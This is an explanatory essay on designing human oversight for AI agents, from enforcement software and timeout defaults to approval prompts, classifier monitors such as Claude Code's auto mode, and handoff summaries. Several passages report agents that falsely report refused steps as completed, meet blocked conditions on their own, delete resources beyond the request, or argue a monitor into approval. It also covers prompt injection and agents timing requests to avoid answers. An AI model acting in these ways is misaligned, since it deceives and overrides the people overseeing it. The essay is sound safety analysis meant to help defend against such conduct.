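*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures how much difference enforcement makes. Agents had to work through a purchasing plan while a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and changed others. They had to do each step once, and only after finishing the steps it depended on. A run succeeded only if the agent made no mistakes in 44 turns.

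The table gives the share of successful runs for one model, Qwen3-235B, on plans with ten steps.

| What the agent had | Without reasoning before each turn | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules and the conversation | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Also an accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| A direct instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| The same instruction, with software refusing forbidden steps | 0.98 | 0.95 |

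In one run, the agent repeated a finished step after the user mentioned it again, even though the checklist marked the step as done. An agent may not act on accurate information it has been given.

With reasoning, the difference between instructing the agent and enforcing the rule was no longer statistically significant. Enforcement may still be worthwhile with a more capable model, because most of the remaining mistakes under enforcement were steps that the agent should have taken but didn't. For the database, such a mistake leaves an old table in place for another week, whereas an agent that ignores an instruction can destroy a table.

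Enforcement depends on accurate records. When Zhang and colleagues introduced an average of about two errors per run into the software's records, success fell from 0.98 to 0.41. The 90-day archiving rule likewise depends on complete logs.

An agent can also meet a badly written rule's conditions by itself. In one version of the experiment, a smaller model asked to do a blocked step sometimes did the earlier steps unprompted, then did the requested one. The software allowed each step because its conditions were true by then. A rule that lets the agent delete any archived table has the same flaw, since the agent can archive a table and then delete it. In the experiment, refusing any step the user hadn't requested solved the problem.

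Enforcement hurt performance when the decision depended on interpreting language. On a test where agents had to recognise cues in free text, enforcing the software's interpretation reduced the smaller model's score from 0.63 to 0.55. The software refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct. The rule "Stop if the instruction is ambiguous" also depends on interpreting language, so it belongs in the agent's instructions, while software can check a rule such as "Stop before deleting a table".

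In the *Organizational Control Layer* of Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), software checks each proposed action and can approve it, change it, block it or pass it to a higher authority. They tested it on AI sellers negotiating with AI buyers that played 50 hostile characters, such as one who invents a family crisis to get a lower price. The share of negotiations with an unsafe action fell from 88% to 0%, and the share ending in an acceptable deal rose from 12% to 96%.

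Much of the benefit came from correcting bad offers instead of only blocking them. If a seller offered $85 when its minimum was $90, the software changed the offer to $90. Shi and colleagues call this escalation, but no person took part, so the results don't show how well the system would work with one. A similar rule for the database would archive a table whenever the agent tries to delete it, and tell both the agent and the overseer about the change.

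Telling the agent that a step was refused matters because it may otherwise report the step as completed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model's messages did this for 70 of 86 refused steps. When the software notified the model of the refusal in the same turn, the false reports stopped completely.

Their software couldn't refer its refusals to a person, so nobody could overrule it when its records were wrong. For the database, software that blocks a deletion should automatically ask the overseer to approve it. If the block was a mistake, the overseer can allow the deletion, and the only harm is having to answer one unnecessary question.

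## Decide what happens when the person does not answer

Software that blocks a deletion and refers it to the overseer works only if the overseer replies. If the request arrives on a Friday evening, the agent may not get a reply until Monday. It could treat the silence as consent, wait, decide for itself, or do something harmless in the meantime. The developer has to choose one of these before the agent starts work.

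### Silence on the telephone

Walker and Whittaker treated a listener's silence as a sign of agreement, but silence indicates agreement only if the listener is following, knows enough to notice a problem and can interrupt.

People on the telephone can show that they understand or agree by saying "yeah" or "uh-huh". In the conversations about assembling a water pump, the apprentices started 73% of the interruptions, often to report a temporary problem so that the instructor would wait. An instructor who heard no complaint therefore had good reason to continue.

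An absent overseer provides no such evidence. Suppose 20% of plans contain a mistake, and a person who reads a mistaken plan objects 90% of the time but never objects to a good one. Their silence lowers the chance of a mistake from 20% to 2.4% if they are certainly reading, but only to 18.5% if there is a 10% chance that they are reading.

"I'll go ahead at noon unless you object" can still be a reasonable message when the action is easy to reverse. It is less reasonable for a permanent deletion, because the agent would delete the data even if the person never saw the message.

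### The Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes office software that often had to deal with people who didn't reply. The software, a team of agents called the Electric Elves, rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch for the researchers' own group at the University of Southern California. Each person had an agent named Friday, which contacted them through their workstation or a handheld device.

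Friday's hardest decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew this better than Friday did, but constant questions would have been a nuisance, and the other attendees needed an answer.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions itself in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (sets of branching if-then rules), one for deciding what to do and one for deciding when to ask. When the rules required Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, leaving colleagues sitting in the meeting room when no answer came.

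The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. This helped, but some serious mistakes followed once the agents were running around the clock:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
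- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had again generalised too far, and it acted when the time limit expired.

The time limit contributed to the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation, but Scerri and colleagues don't blame it for the other two mistakes. The repeated postponements came from a rule that was reasonable for each delay but didn't account for their combined nuisance. An agent that reminded its overseer about the same request every five minutes would have a similar fault.

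### Plan who gets the decision next

Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences that specify who gets a decision, for how long, and what happens if they do not answer.

In their notation, H stands for the human and A for the agent. H(5)A means that the human has up to five minutes to decide, and then the agent decides. H alone means that the agent waits indefinitely for the human. The Electric Elves started with H and moved to H(5)A.

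A strategy can also include a delay action, written D, which changes arrangements with other people to gain time. For example, Friday could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes. Under HDHA, it would ask its user, postpone the meeting, give the user more time, and finally decide for itself. Each postponement does more harm than the last because the other people become more annoyed.

The model compares strategies using four elements:

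- **Decision quality:** how good each party's decision is likely to be, including the harm a mistake would do.
- **Reply times:** how likely each party is to respond by a given time.
- **Waiting cost:** how much harm the lack of a decision has done by that time.
- **Delay actions:** what a delay costs and how much it reduces the cost of waiting.

For a strategy that gives the human until time T and then lets the agent decide, the expected utility is

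EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the total loss from waiting. The integral covers replies that come in time, and the rest of the formula covers cases where the agent has to decide. If a strategy includes a delay, the calculation subtracts a penalty for the delay and uses the lower waiting loss afterwards.

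Scerri and colleagues point out that Horvitz's rule for deciding whether to ask has no term for the possibility that nobody replies. They also note that research on mixed-initiative decision-making generally assumes the person is always available.

The analysis found no strategy that is best in every situation. A delay is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because an absent person won't use the extra time and an attentive one doesn't need it. If waiting costs rise steadily and a reply is equally likely at every moment, an agent that was right to hand over the decision has no reason to take it back later, because the expected benefit of waiting longer never changes.

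### How the new version performed

The new Friday used a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing a sequence of actions when their results are uncertain. The process covered 2,800 possible situations for each meeting, and Friday never postponed a meeting more than three times.

Users took five minutes on average to reply when they were at a workstation and an hour when Friday contacted them through a handheld device. People took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. The table shows the model's expected utilities for a small meeting in which the user had an active role.

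| Where the user is | A: the agent decides at once | H: wait without limit | HA: ask, then the agent decides | HDA: ask, postpone, then the agent decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| At the meeting location | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |

Waiting without limit scores badly because the model's penalty for waiting rises exponentially while people sit in the meeting room. Postponing is slightly better than not postponing when the user is in the office, but clearly worse when the user is away.

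Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually ordered at least half of those delays on their own. None of the serious mistakes happened again. In most of the remaining errors, the agent asked the user a few minutes too early. Some people started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

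The researchers tested the system in their own office, where a mistake could at worst disrupt a meeting. But they also ran simulations with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable party and wait. When it grew quickly, the best strategy usually gave that party a short time to answer and then let the agent decide.

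A simple strategy can be enough if circumstances hardly change. The researchers had used a Markov decision process to decide when to stop taking bids for a presentation slot. They replaced it with three lines of code that carried out HA, the strategy of asking the person first and letting the agent decide if no answer comes. In a test on old records, both versions closed the bidding at about the same time.

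The simulations also showed that Friday asked less often as the expected reply time grew, and eventually made every decision itself. That is sensible when a meeting has to start, but the same behavior would give an agent that can delete a company's records the most freedom when nobody is there to object.

### A deletion that nobody answers

The formula gives a similar result for the database. Suppose the agent has asked whether it may delete a table. The person's decision is worth 10, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5 from that value. Replies take 10 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, so a reply is equally likely in every minute that the agent is still waiting. These values are illustrative.

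If the agent waits without limit, the result is worth 10 − (0.5 × 10) = 5.

Under H(5)A, the chance of a reply within five minutes is 1 − e^(−5/10), or about 0.393. The agent waits 3.93 minutes on average, which costs 1.97. If its own decision is worth 2, the strategy is worth

(0.393 × 10) + (0.607 × 2) − 1.97 ≈ 3.2

If the agent would instead delete a table that the company needs, its decision might be worth −20. The strategy is then worth −10.2.

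Now suppose the person has gone home and the mean reply time is 480 minutes. Waiting without limit is worth 10 − (0.5 × 480) = −230.

| Strategy | Mean reply of 10 minutes | Mean reply of 480 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait without limit | 5.0 | −230.0 |
| H(5)A, if the agent's decision is worth 2 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| H(5)A, if the agent makes the bad deletion | −10.2 | −22.2 |
| Make the bad deletion at once | −20.0 | −20.0 |
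| Keep the table after five minutes and leave the question open | 8.0 | 7.5 |

When the person is away, even the bad deletion scores far better than waiting. It starts to score better once the mean reply time passes 60 minutes, which is how long Electric Elves users took to answer on a handheld device. Increasing the penalty so that the bad deletion is worth −200 only raises that threshold to seven hours.

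The result depends on the penalty for waiting rising forever. Scerri and colleagues' model includes a deadline after which the penalty stops rising. If it stopped rising after 40 minutes in this example, waiting would be worth −9.2 with the person away, and the agent should wait. An unused table usually takes up the same space on Monday as on Friday, so a developer should check whether a delay does any harm before letting an agent act to avoid one.

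The last row shows the advantage of a safe default. It assumes that once the agent decides to keep the table for now, everyone can get on with their work and the waiting cost stops. The person can still decide later, and that decision is still worth 10. Deleting the table would also end the waiting, but it would leave the person nothing to decide.

A safe default also removes a bad incentive. If an unanswered request became permission after five minutes, an agent trained to finish its tasks could do better by asking at night, when people are less likely to answer. It gains nothing from this timing if the table stays in place without a reply.

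Doing nothing isn't always safe, however. If an agent discovers at three in the morning that someone is copying customer records, waiting until nine could be the worst choice. A good default would be a limited, reversible step, such as suspending the account involved. A person with authority should choose these defaults in advance for each kind of action, because an agent that makes up the default when the time runs out is deciding for itself.

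### Actions that users rule out

The Electric Elves' users wanted guarantees as well as good average performance, so Scerri and colleagues let them set safety constraints that forbade or required particular situations or actions. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade them to act without asking in certain situations, and a user could limit this rule to times when they were in the office and knew they would answer.

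A constraint can also affect earlier steps, because the agent must avoid any situation in which the user's constraints rule out every action. Suppose the database agent may never delete a table without an answer. If copying tables to an archive could fill the disk and leave deletion as the only way to keep the database running, the agent would have to avoid making those copies.

The researchers combined the ten different constraints from all their users. These removed 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations and reduced the average number of actions available in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. The agents still had many decisions to make, so the constraints could not replace the calculation.

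For the database, the overseer could forbid permanent deletion without an explicit answer, however long the wait. The agent could then use the formula to choose among the remaining options, such as sending a reminder, asking someone else or moving on to another task. Under this rule, a bad estimate of the waiting cost could waste time but could not lead the agent to delete a table without an answer.

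### What a car must do when its driver doesn't respond

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) combines a time limit with a safe default. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without further input from the driver. The regulation came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

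When the system can't continue, it must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over.

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately | Show a visual signal with a sound or a warning the driver can feel, suspend activities such as films on its displays, and keep driving |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthen the warning, including one the driver can feel if the car is moving |
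| After 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver still hasn't taken over, start bringing the car to a stop with its hazard lights on |
| Once it has stopped | Stay there until a person moves it |

The car can begin stopping sooner if a severe failure occurs. Whether ten seconds is enough for someone who was watching a film depends on how quickly drivers can take over.

The car must also check whether the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it asks them to take over. Similarly, an agent could ask its overseer to confirm that they are available before it starts a job that will need their approval. A green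 dot beside the overseer's name in a chat program would be weak evidence, because it may show only that their computer is on.

When an event is predictable, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, the car must ask early enough that it could still stop completely before the event if nobody responded. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a deadline. If the nightly billing job starts at ten and restoring its table takes an hour, the agent must be ready to start by nine, so the person's time to answer has to end before then.

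The regulation also gives the car more freedom if its fallback is better. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. By the same principle, an agent could work unattended only on tables that it can restore.

But stopping an agent can be harder than stopping a car. If the agent halts after moving half of the records in a table, the billing job may fail. The developer therefore has to define a safe state, such as one where every table is either entirely archived or entirely in place, and make sure the agent can reach it without help.

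Some vehicles will have no driver to ask. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The forum also amended existing rules to cover vehicles without traditional driver controls. Such vehicles always need a fallback that doesn't depend on a driver taking over.

### How agent software pauses and resumes

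An agent can wait for days without keeping a program running if the software saves its place. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, does this with the `interrupt` function, which a developer puts at the point where the agent needs a person. According to LangChain's *Interrupts* guide, LangGraph then saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely for an answer. To resume, the developer's program supplies the answer and an identifier for the saved state. LangChain warns that if the program uses a new identifier by mistake, the agent starts again with an empty state.

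Resuming a paused agent can repeat work. Remote OpenClaw's *langgraph human in the loop* guide explains that the interrupted step restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that step emails the customers and then asks about a deletion, the customers get the email twice. The developer should put actions like the email in a separate step or after the question, or make them safe to repeat.

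The Electric Elves also originally waited indefinitely for an answer. Waiting is safe for the tables because the agent deletes nothing, but the job could sit unfinished for weeks without anyone noticing. A developer can add a timer that resumes the agent with "no answer" as the reply. The program must then treat "no answer" as a refusal. If it instead deletes the table unless the reply is "no", it will delete the table when the timer runs out.

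Agents that work for other agents need a way to report that they are waiting. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced for passing tasks between agents, has an "input required" state. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference describes this as an interrupted state, so the task can continue once the input arrives, whereas completed, failed, cancelled and rejected are final states. According to Google, the protocol can also send notifications about long tasks to a web address, so the requester doesn't have to stay connected. The Model Context Protocol has a status similar to "input required" in its extension for long-running tasks.

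"Input required" doesn't guarantee that a person will provide the input. AG2's *Advanced* guide shows that AG2, another framework for building agents, handles the request by calling a function written by the developer and continuing with whatever it returns. The function in the guide asks a person to type a reply, but a developer could write one that always returns "yes". For a deletion, the software should therefore record who answered and check that they had the authority to answer.

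A late answer can also leave the agent with outdated evidence. LangGraph restores the agent's earlier state, but the database may have changed since then. If the person approves a deletion on Monday, the agent may still have Friday's evidence that nothing reads the table. Mirsky and colleagues want agents to account for slow replies and for actions already under way.

A strategy for one table might look like this:

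| When | What the agent does if nobody has answered |
| --- | --- |
| At the start | Asks the head of billing about the table and continues with other work |
| After one hour | Keeps the table for now and sends one reminder |
| The next working morning | Asks a deputy who has the same authority |
| After a week | Closes the request and reports that the table is still there |

If an approval arrives before the request closes, the agent checks the logs again before deleting anything. If a job has started reading the table since the agent first asked, the agent keeps the table and asks again with the new information. After the request closes, a "yes" to it no longer permits the deletion, and the agent has to make a new request.

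## Make each request one that a person can judge

A person who answers every request promptly can still approve the wrong deletion. They may get so many requests that they stop reading them, or the request may leave out what they need to know. Sending fewer requests helps only with the first problem.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked people for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence for having a second AI check these actions instead.

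A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937, or 89%. The table shows how these decisions overlapped.

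| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because about five in six did so even early on. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

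The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. Testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester faced only one dangerous command. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused during the study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an engineer would catch a bad command on the company's own database, but it is low enough that a stream of prompts shouldn't be the main safeguard.

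In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They could still be reviewing carefully, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one command in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

By comparison, users reject 39% of plans. Plans come up less often than commands and are usually easier to understand. They also contain more to disagree with, so many of these rejections may be about taste rather than danger. Still, people seem to read plans, which is a reason to ask once about all 14 tables instead of 14 times.

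People who receive too many prompts also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off. Adding a prompt for every small action may therefore lead users to turn off all prompts.

### Let a second AI approve routine actions

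Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what Claude Code does instead of prompting the user. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project also skip the check, because people can review them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it processes the same information again and reasons before giving a final answer.

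Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the two passes together 0.4%. The second pass also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the projects it protects.

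The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. The classifier did worse on cases where the agent overstepped when it also received the explanations and results.

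In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. It could make the same mistake with "remove the unused tables".

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach or asks the person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the person for approval. If it is running without an interface for asking, it stops.

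In the database case, the classifier would receive the person's request and each deletion command, but not the results of the agent's log search, so it couldn't distinguish the billing table from the other 13. If it worked as Anthropic intends, it would block the permanent deletion of any table that the person hadn't named. In a very similar example from Anthropic, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches of code, and Claude chose some shared ones itself and tried to delete them. An agent that kept trying to delete tables would soon reach the limit of three blocks, and the person would have to decide after all.

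A second AI doesn't get tired, but it has no authority of its own. It can only estimate what the person has already permitted, so the wording of the original request matters more than when a person approves each step. It also lacks information that never appears in the conversation, such as the date of the next audit. If it runs on a model similar to the agent's, the two may make some of the same mistakes. When a decision does return to the person, they need a fuller explanation than if they had approved every step, because they haven't been following the work.

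Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports the controlled study, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and a model graded the sessions.

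In a blog post that shares the announcement's title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past auto mode. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Anthropic had paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attacks worked against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

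Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that auto mode might not catch. A software package includes an instruction to fetch some files with a second package before running its tests. Each command looks routine, but the second package steals data. Willison would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For the database, that could mean giving the agent a way to archive tables but no way to delete them.

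Auto mode can reduce the number of requests, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Permanently deleting a company's tables is such a change, so a person has to judge this request.

### What an approver needs besides a button

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that a person overseeing an agent can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can observe what it is doing, and have real control over it. Putting a person in the loop is therefore not enough to make an agent safe. Passi and Singh found that builders concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. The person can then become what Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

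Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why checking the result may not be enough. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent initially passed. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed its steps. A database agent could similarly check one day of logs, when the billing job happened not to run, and produce a list of unused tables that looked as convincing as one based on a year of logs.

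Showing the person everything doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, far more than anyone would read to check two city names.

A researcher in the laboratory had a better way to check the agent's work on a task about how flies walk. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. If the two lines didn't alternate, he knew immediately that something was wrong. The plot couldn't reveal every error, since the lines would still alternate if the agent shifted all its labels by one video frame, but it gave him a sign he understood. For the database, the date each table was last read could serve the same purpose.

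Passi and Singh's evidence is qualitative, and they don't test whether better displays lead to better decisions, but their case studies make it hard to believe that an "Approve" button is enough. They also hold employers responsible for giving overseers the time, training and authority to act on what they find. Redesigning the request can't replace these.

### Sum up before handing over

People on the telephone often sum up before they give up control, as Whittaker and Stenton's support calls showed. The summary signals that the listener can take the lead. It also states what the speaker thinks they have agreed, so the listener can object. When the client in the disc call began to repeat the expert's advice, the expert could have corrected any misunderstanding before the client touched the disc.

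An agent asking for approval is at a similar point, because it is about to hand someone else a decision. But both people on the telephone had heard the whole conversation, while an overseer may have been doing other work for hours, so the agent's summary has to inform the overseer as well as remind them.

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a monitoring program that detects when an agent is repeating itself or taking too long and hands the task to a person. The person receives the original request, the partial results, and a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. In Xu's test, the success rate rose from 75.8% to 83.6% with the monitor. But only three of the 517 monitored runs led to a handoff, and one of those counted as a success, so handoffs explain almost none of the improvement. The runs also averaged about a tenth of a millisecond, too short for a person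 to have read anything. The design is sensible, but Xu's results don't show that the summary helps.

Hospitals provide much better evidence, because doctors finishing a shift hand over patients to doctors who may never have met them. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a standard handoff procedure called I-PASS in nine hospitals. Each letter of the name stands for something a handoff should contain, and the last column of the table below applies each part to the database case.

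| Part of I-PASS | What it covers | For the 14 tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | How urgent or serious the case is | Whether anyone can reverse the deletion |
| Patient summary | What has happened so far and the current plan | What the person asked for and what the agent found |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | The exact decision that the person has to make |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong and how to respond | What the agent will do if nobody answers |
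| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The person confirms which tables they mean |

The researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions, comparing six months before the programme with six months after it. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harms fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs included more of the required information but took about as long, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

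The study had no control group, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed. But harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed at about the same rate, which makes a general improvement in patients' health a less likely explanation. The programme also included workshops, practice sessions, feedback from senior staff and a publicity campaign, and the study can't show which part mattered most. A developer who copied the five headings into an approval request would copy only a small part of what the hospitals did.

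Better handoffs also don't guarantee better results. At three of the nine hospitals, handoffs improved but errors did not fall significantly. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. They found improvements in eight of nine required elements that lasted at least 18 months, but no significant difference in how many patients returned to hospital within 30 or 90 days.

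Having the receiver repeat the main points is the part that approval requests most often lack. Clicking "Approve" doesn't show what the person thinks they have approved. Software could require them to type a table's name before deleting it, but that would show only that they had seen the name, not that they knew a billing job was reading the table. Typing 14 names would also soon become another habit. A better check would ask the person to select the tables they want to delete, with none preselected.

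### Confirm who has the decision

Pilots also repeat things back, but they do it because two people can operate the same controls. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a spoken exchange in three steps. An instructor who wants a student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student replies, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The instructor should also look to see that the student has the controls. When handing them back, the student keeps flying until the instructor has said, "I have the flight controls."

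The agency, which regulates US aviation, attributes numerous accidents to confusion about who had control. It calls the procedure proven but gives no accident counts and reports no trial, so the evidence is much weaker than for I-PASS. The reasoning is still easy to follow, because under the procedure somebody is always flying and both people have said who it is.

The pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had a less exact exchange. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, when the autopilot disengaged, one pilot said, "I have the controls," and the other answered, "All right." In Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447*, a commentator who had read the cockpit transcript wrote that the two first officers never seemed to clearly understand who was flying. The pilot who wasn't designated to fly also moved the controls at some points. This is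 one commentator's interpretation, and the vague reply doesn't by itself explain the crash. Under the 1988 dialogue rules, "All right" is an empty prompt, like the "OK" that the person types under the list of tables.

An agent and its overseer can each assume that the other is checking the billing table. To prevent this, the agent should tell the person in writing that the decision is theirs and that it will keep the table until they decide. The person could then press a button marked "I'll decide about this table", and the software would record their name beside the request. Until someone agrees to make the decision, the agent remains responsible for keeping the table safe, just as a student pilot keeps flying until the instructor takes the controls.

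### Allow time to understand

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people take over from automated cars, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies produced 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

That seems well within the ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives a driver before the car begins to stop. But the studies timed the driver's first braking, steering or button press, and a driver can do any of these before understanding the situation. Nearly all the studies also used simulators.

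Martens and Zhang (2020) acknowledge in slides from a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that the analysis covers how quickly people took over and not how well. They add that averages hide the slowest people and that collisions come from the extremes. Approving 14 deletions two seconds after a request appears would count as a fast response by the same measure.

The differences between conditions are more useful than the average. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to respond. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a warning with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, although few studies compared them. They were also about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that people took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time, so the figures partly reflect how long people thought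 they could take.

A person has to respond quickly to a request from a moving car, but a decision about an unused table can wait. If the request reaches someone's phone during a meeting, the software should let them postpone the decision until they can look at the evidence. A countdown beside the "Approve" button would probably make answers faster but not better.

### Decide how much of the history to pass on

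Experiments with models taking over from each other suggest that a person taking over from an agent shouldn't necessarily receive as much of its history as possible. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model start a programming task and another finish it, in a set of 58,000 runs on 500 tasks. They paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same company and switched between them in both directions, but no human took over in any of the runs.

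The new model always received the files the old one had edited. Depending on the method, it also received the full history of the work, a summary written by either model, or nothing more. The table shows how much of the quality difference between the two models each method recovered. A score of 0% means the result was no better than the cheaper model's work alone, and 100% means it was as good as the stronger model's.

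| What the new model received besides the files | Claude, cheaper to stronger | GPT, cheaper to stronger | Claude, stronger to cheaper | GPT, stronger to cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| A summary by the old model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| A summary by the new model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing more | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger models did best without the cheaper model's history, perhaps because the history led them to repeat its mistakes. When the cheaper models took over without the stronger model's history, they had to work out again what it had already learned, and they did worst. With Claude, passing the full history to the stronger model solved 69.2% of the tasks at $1.61 each, whereas abandoning the attempt and starting again with the stronger model would have solved 79.2% at $0.90 each, including the cost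 of the abandoned work.

The pattern doesn't hold for every task. Ganz and colleagues found that when a user revealed the requirements gradually, the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of the difference with the full history. On questions that required web searches, the stronger GPT model recovered 95.8%. The history in these tasks contained requirements or evidence that the new model needed, whereas in the programming tasks it had the complete task description from the start.

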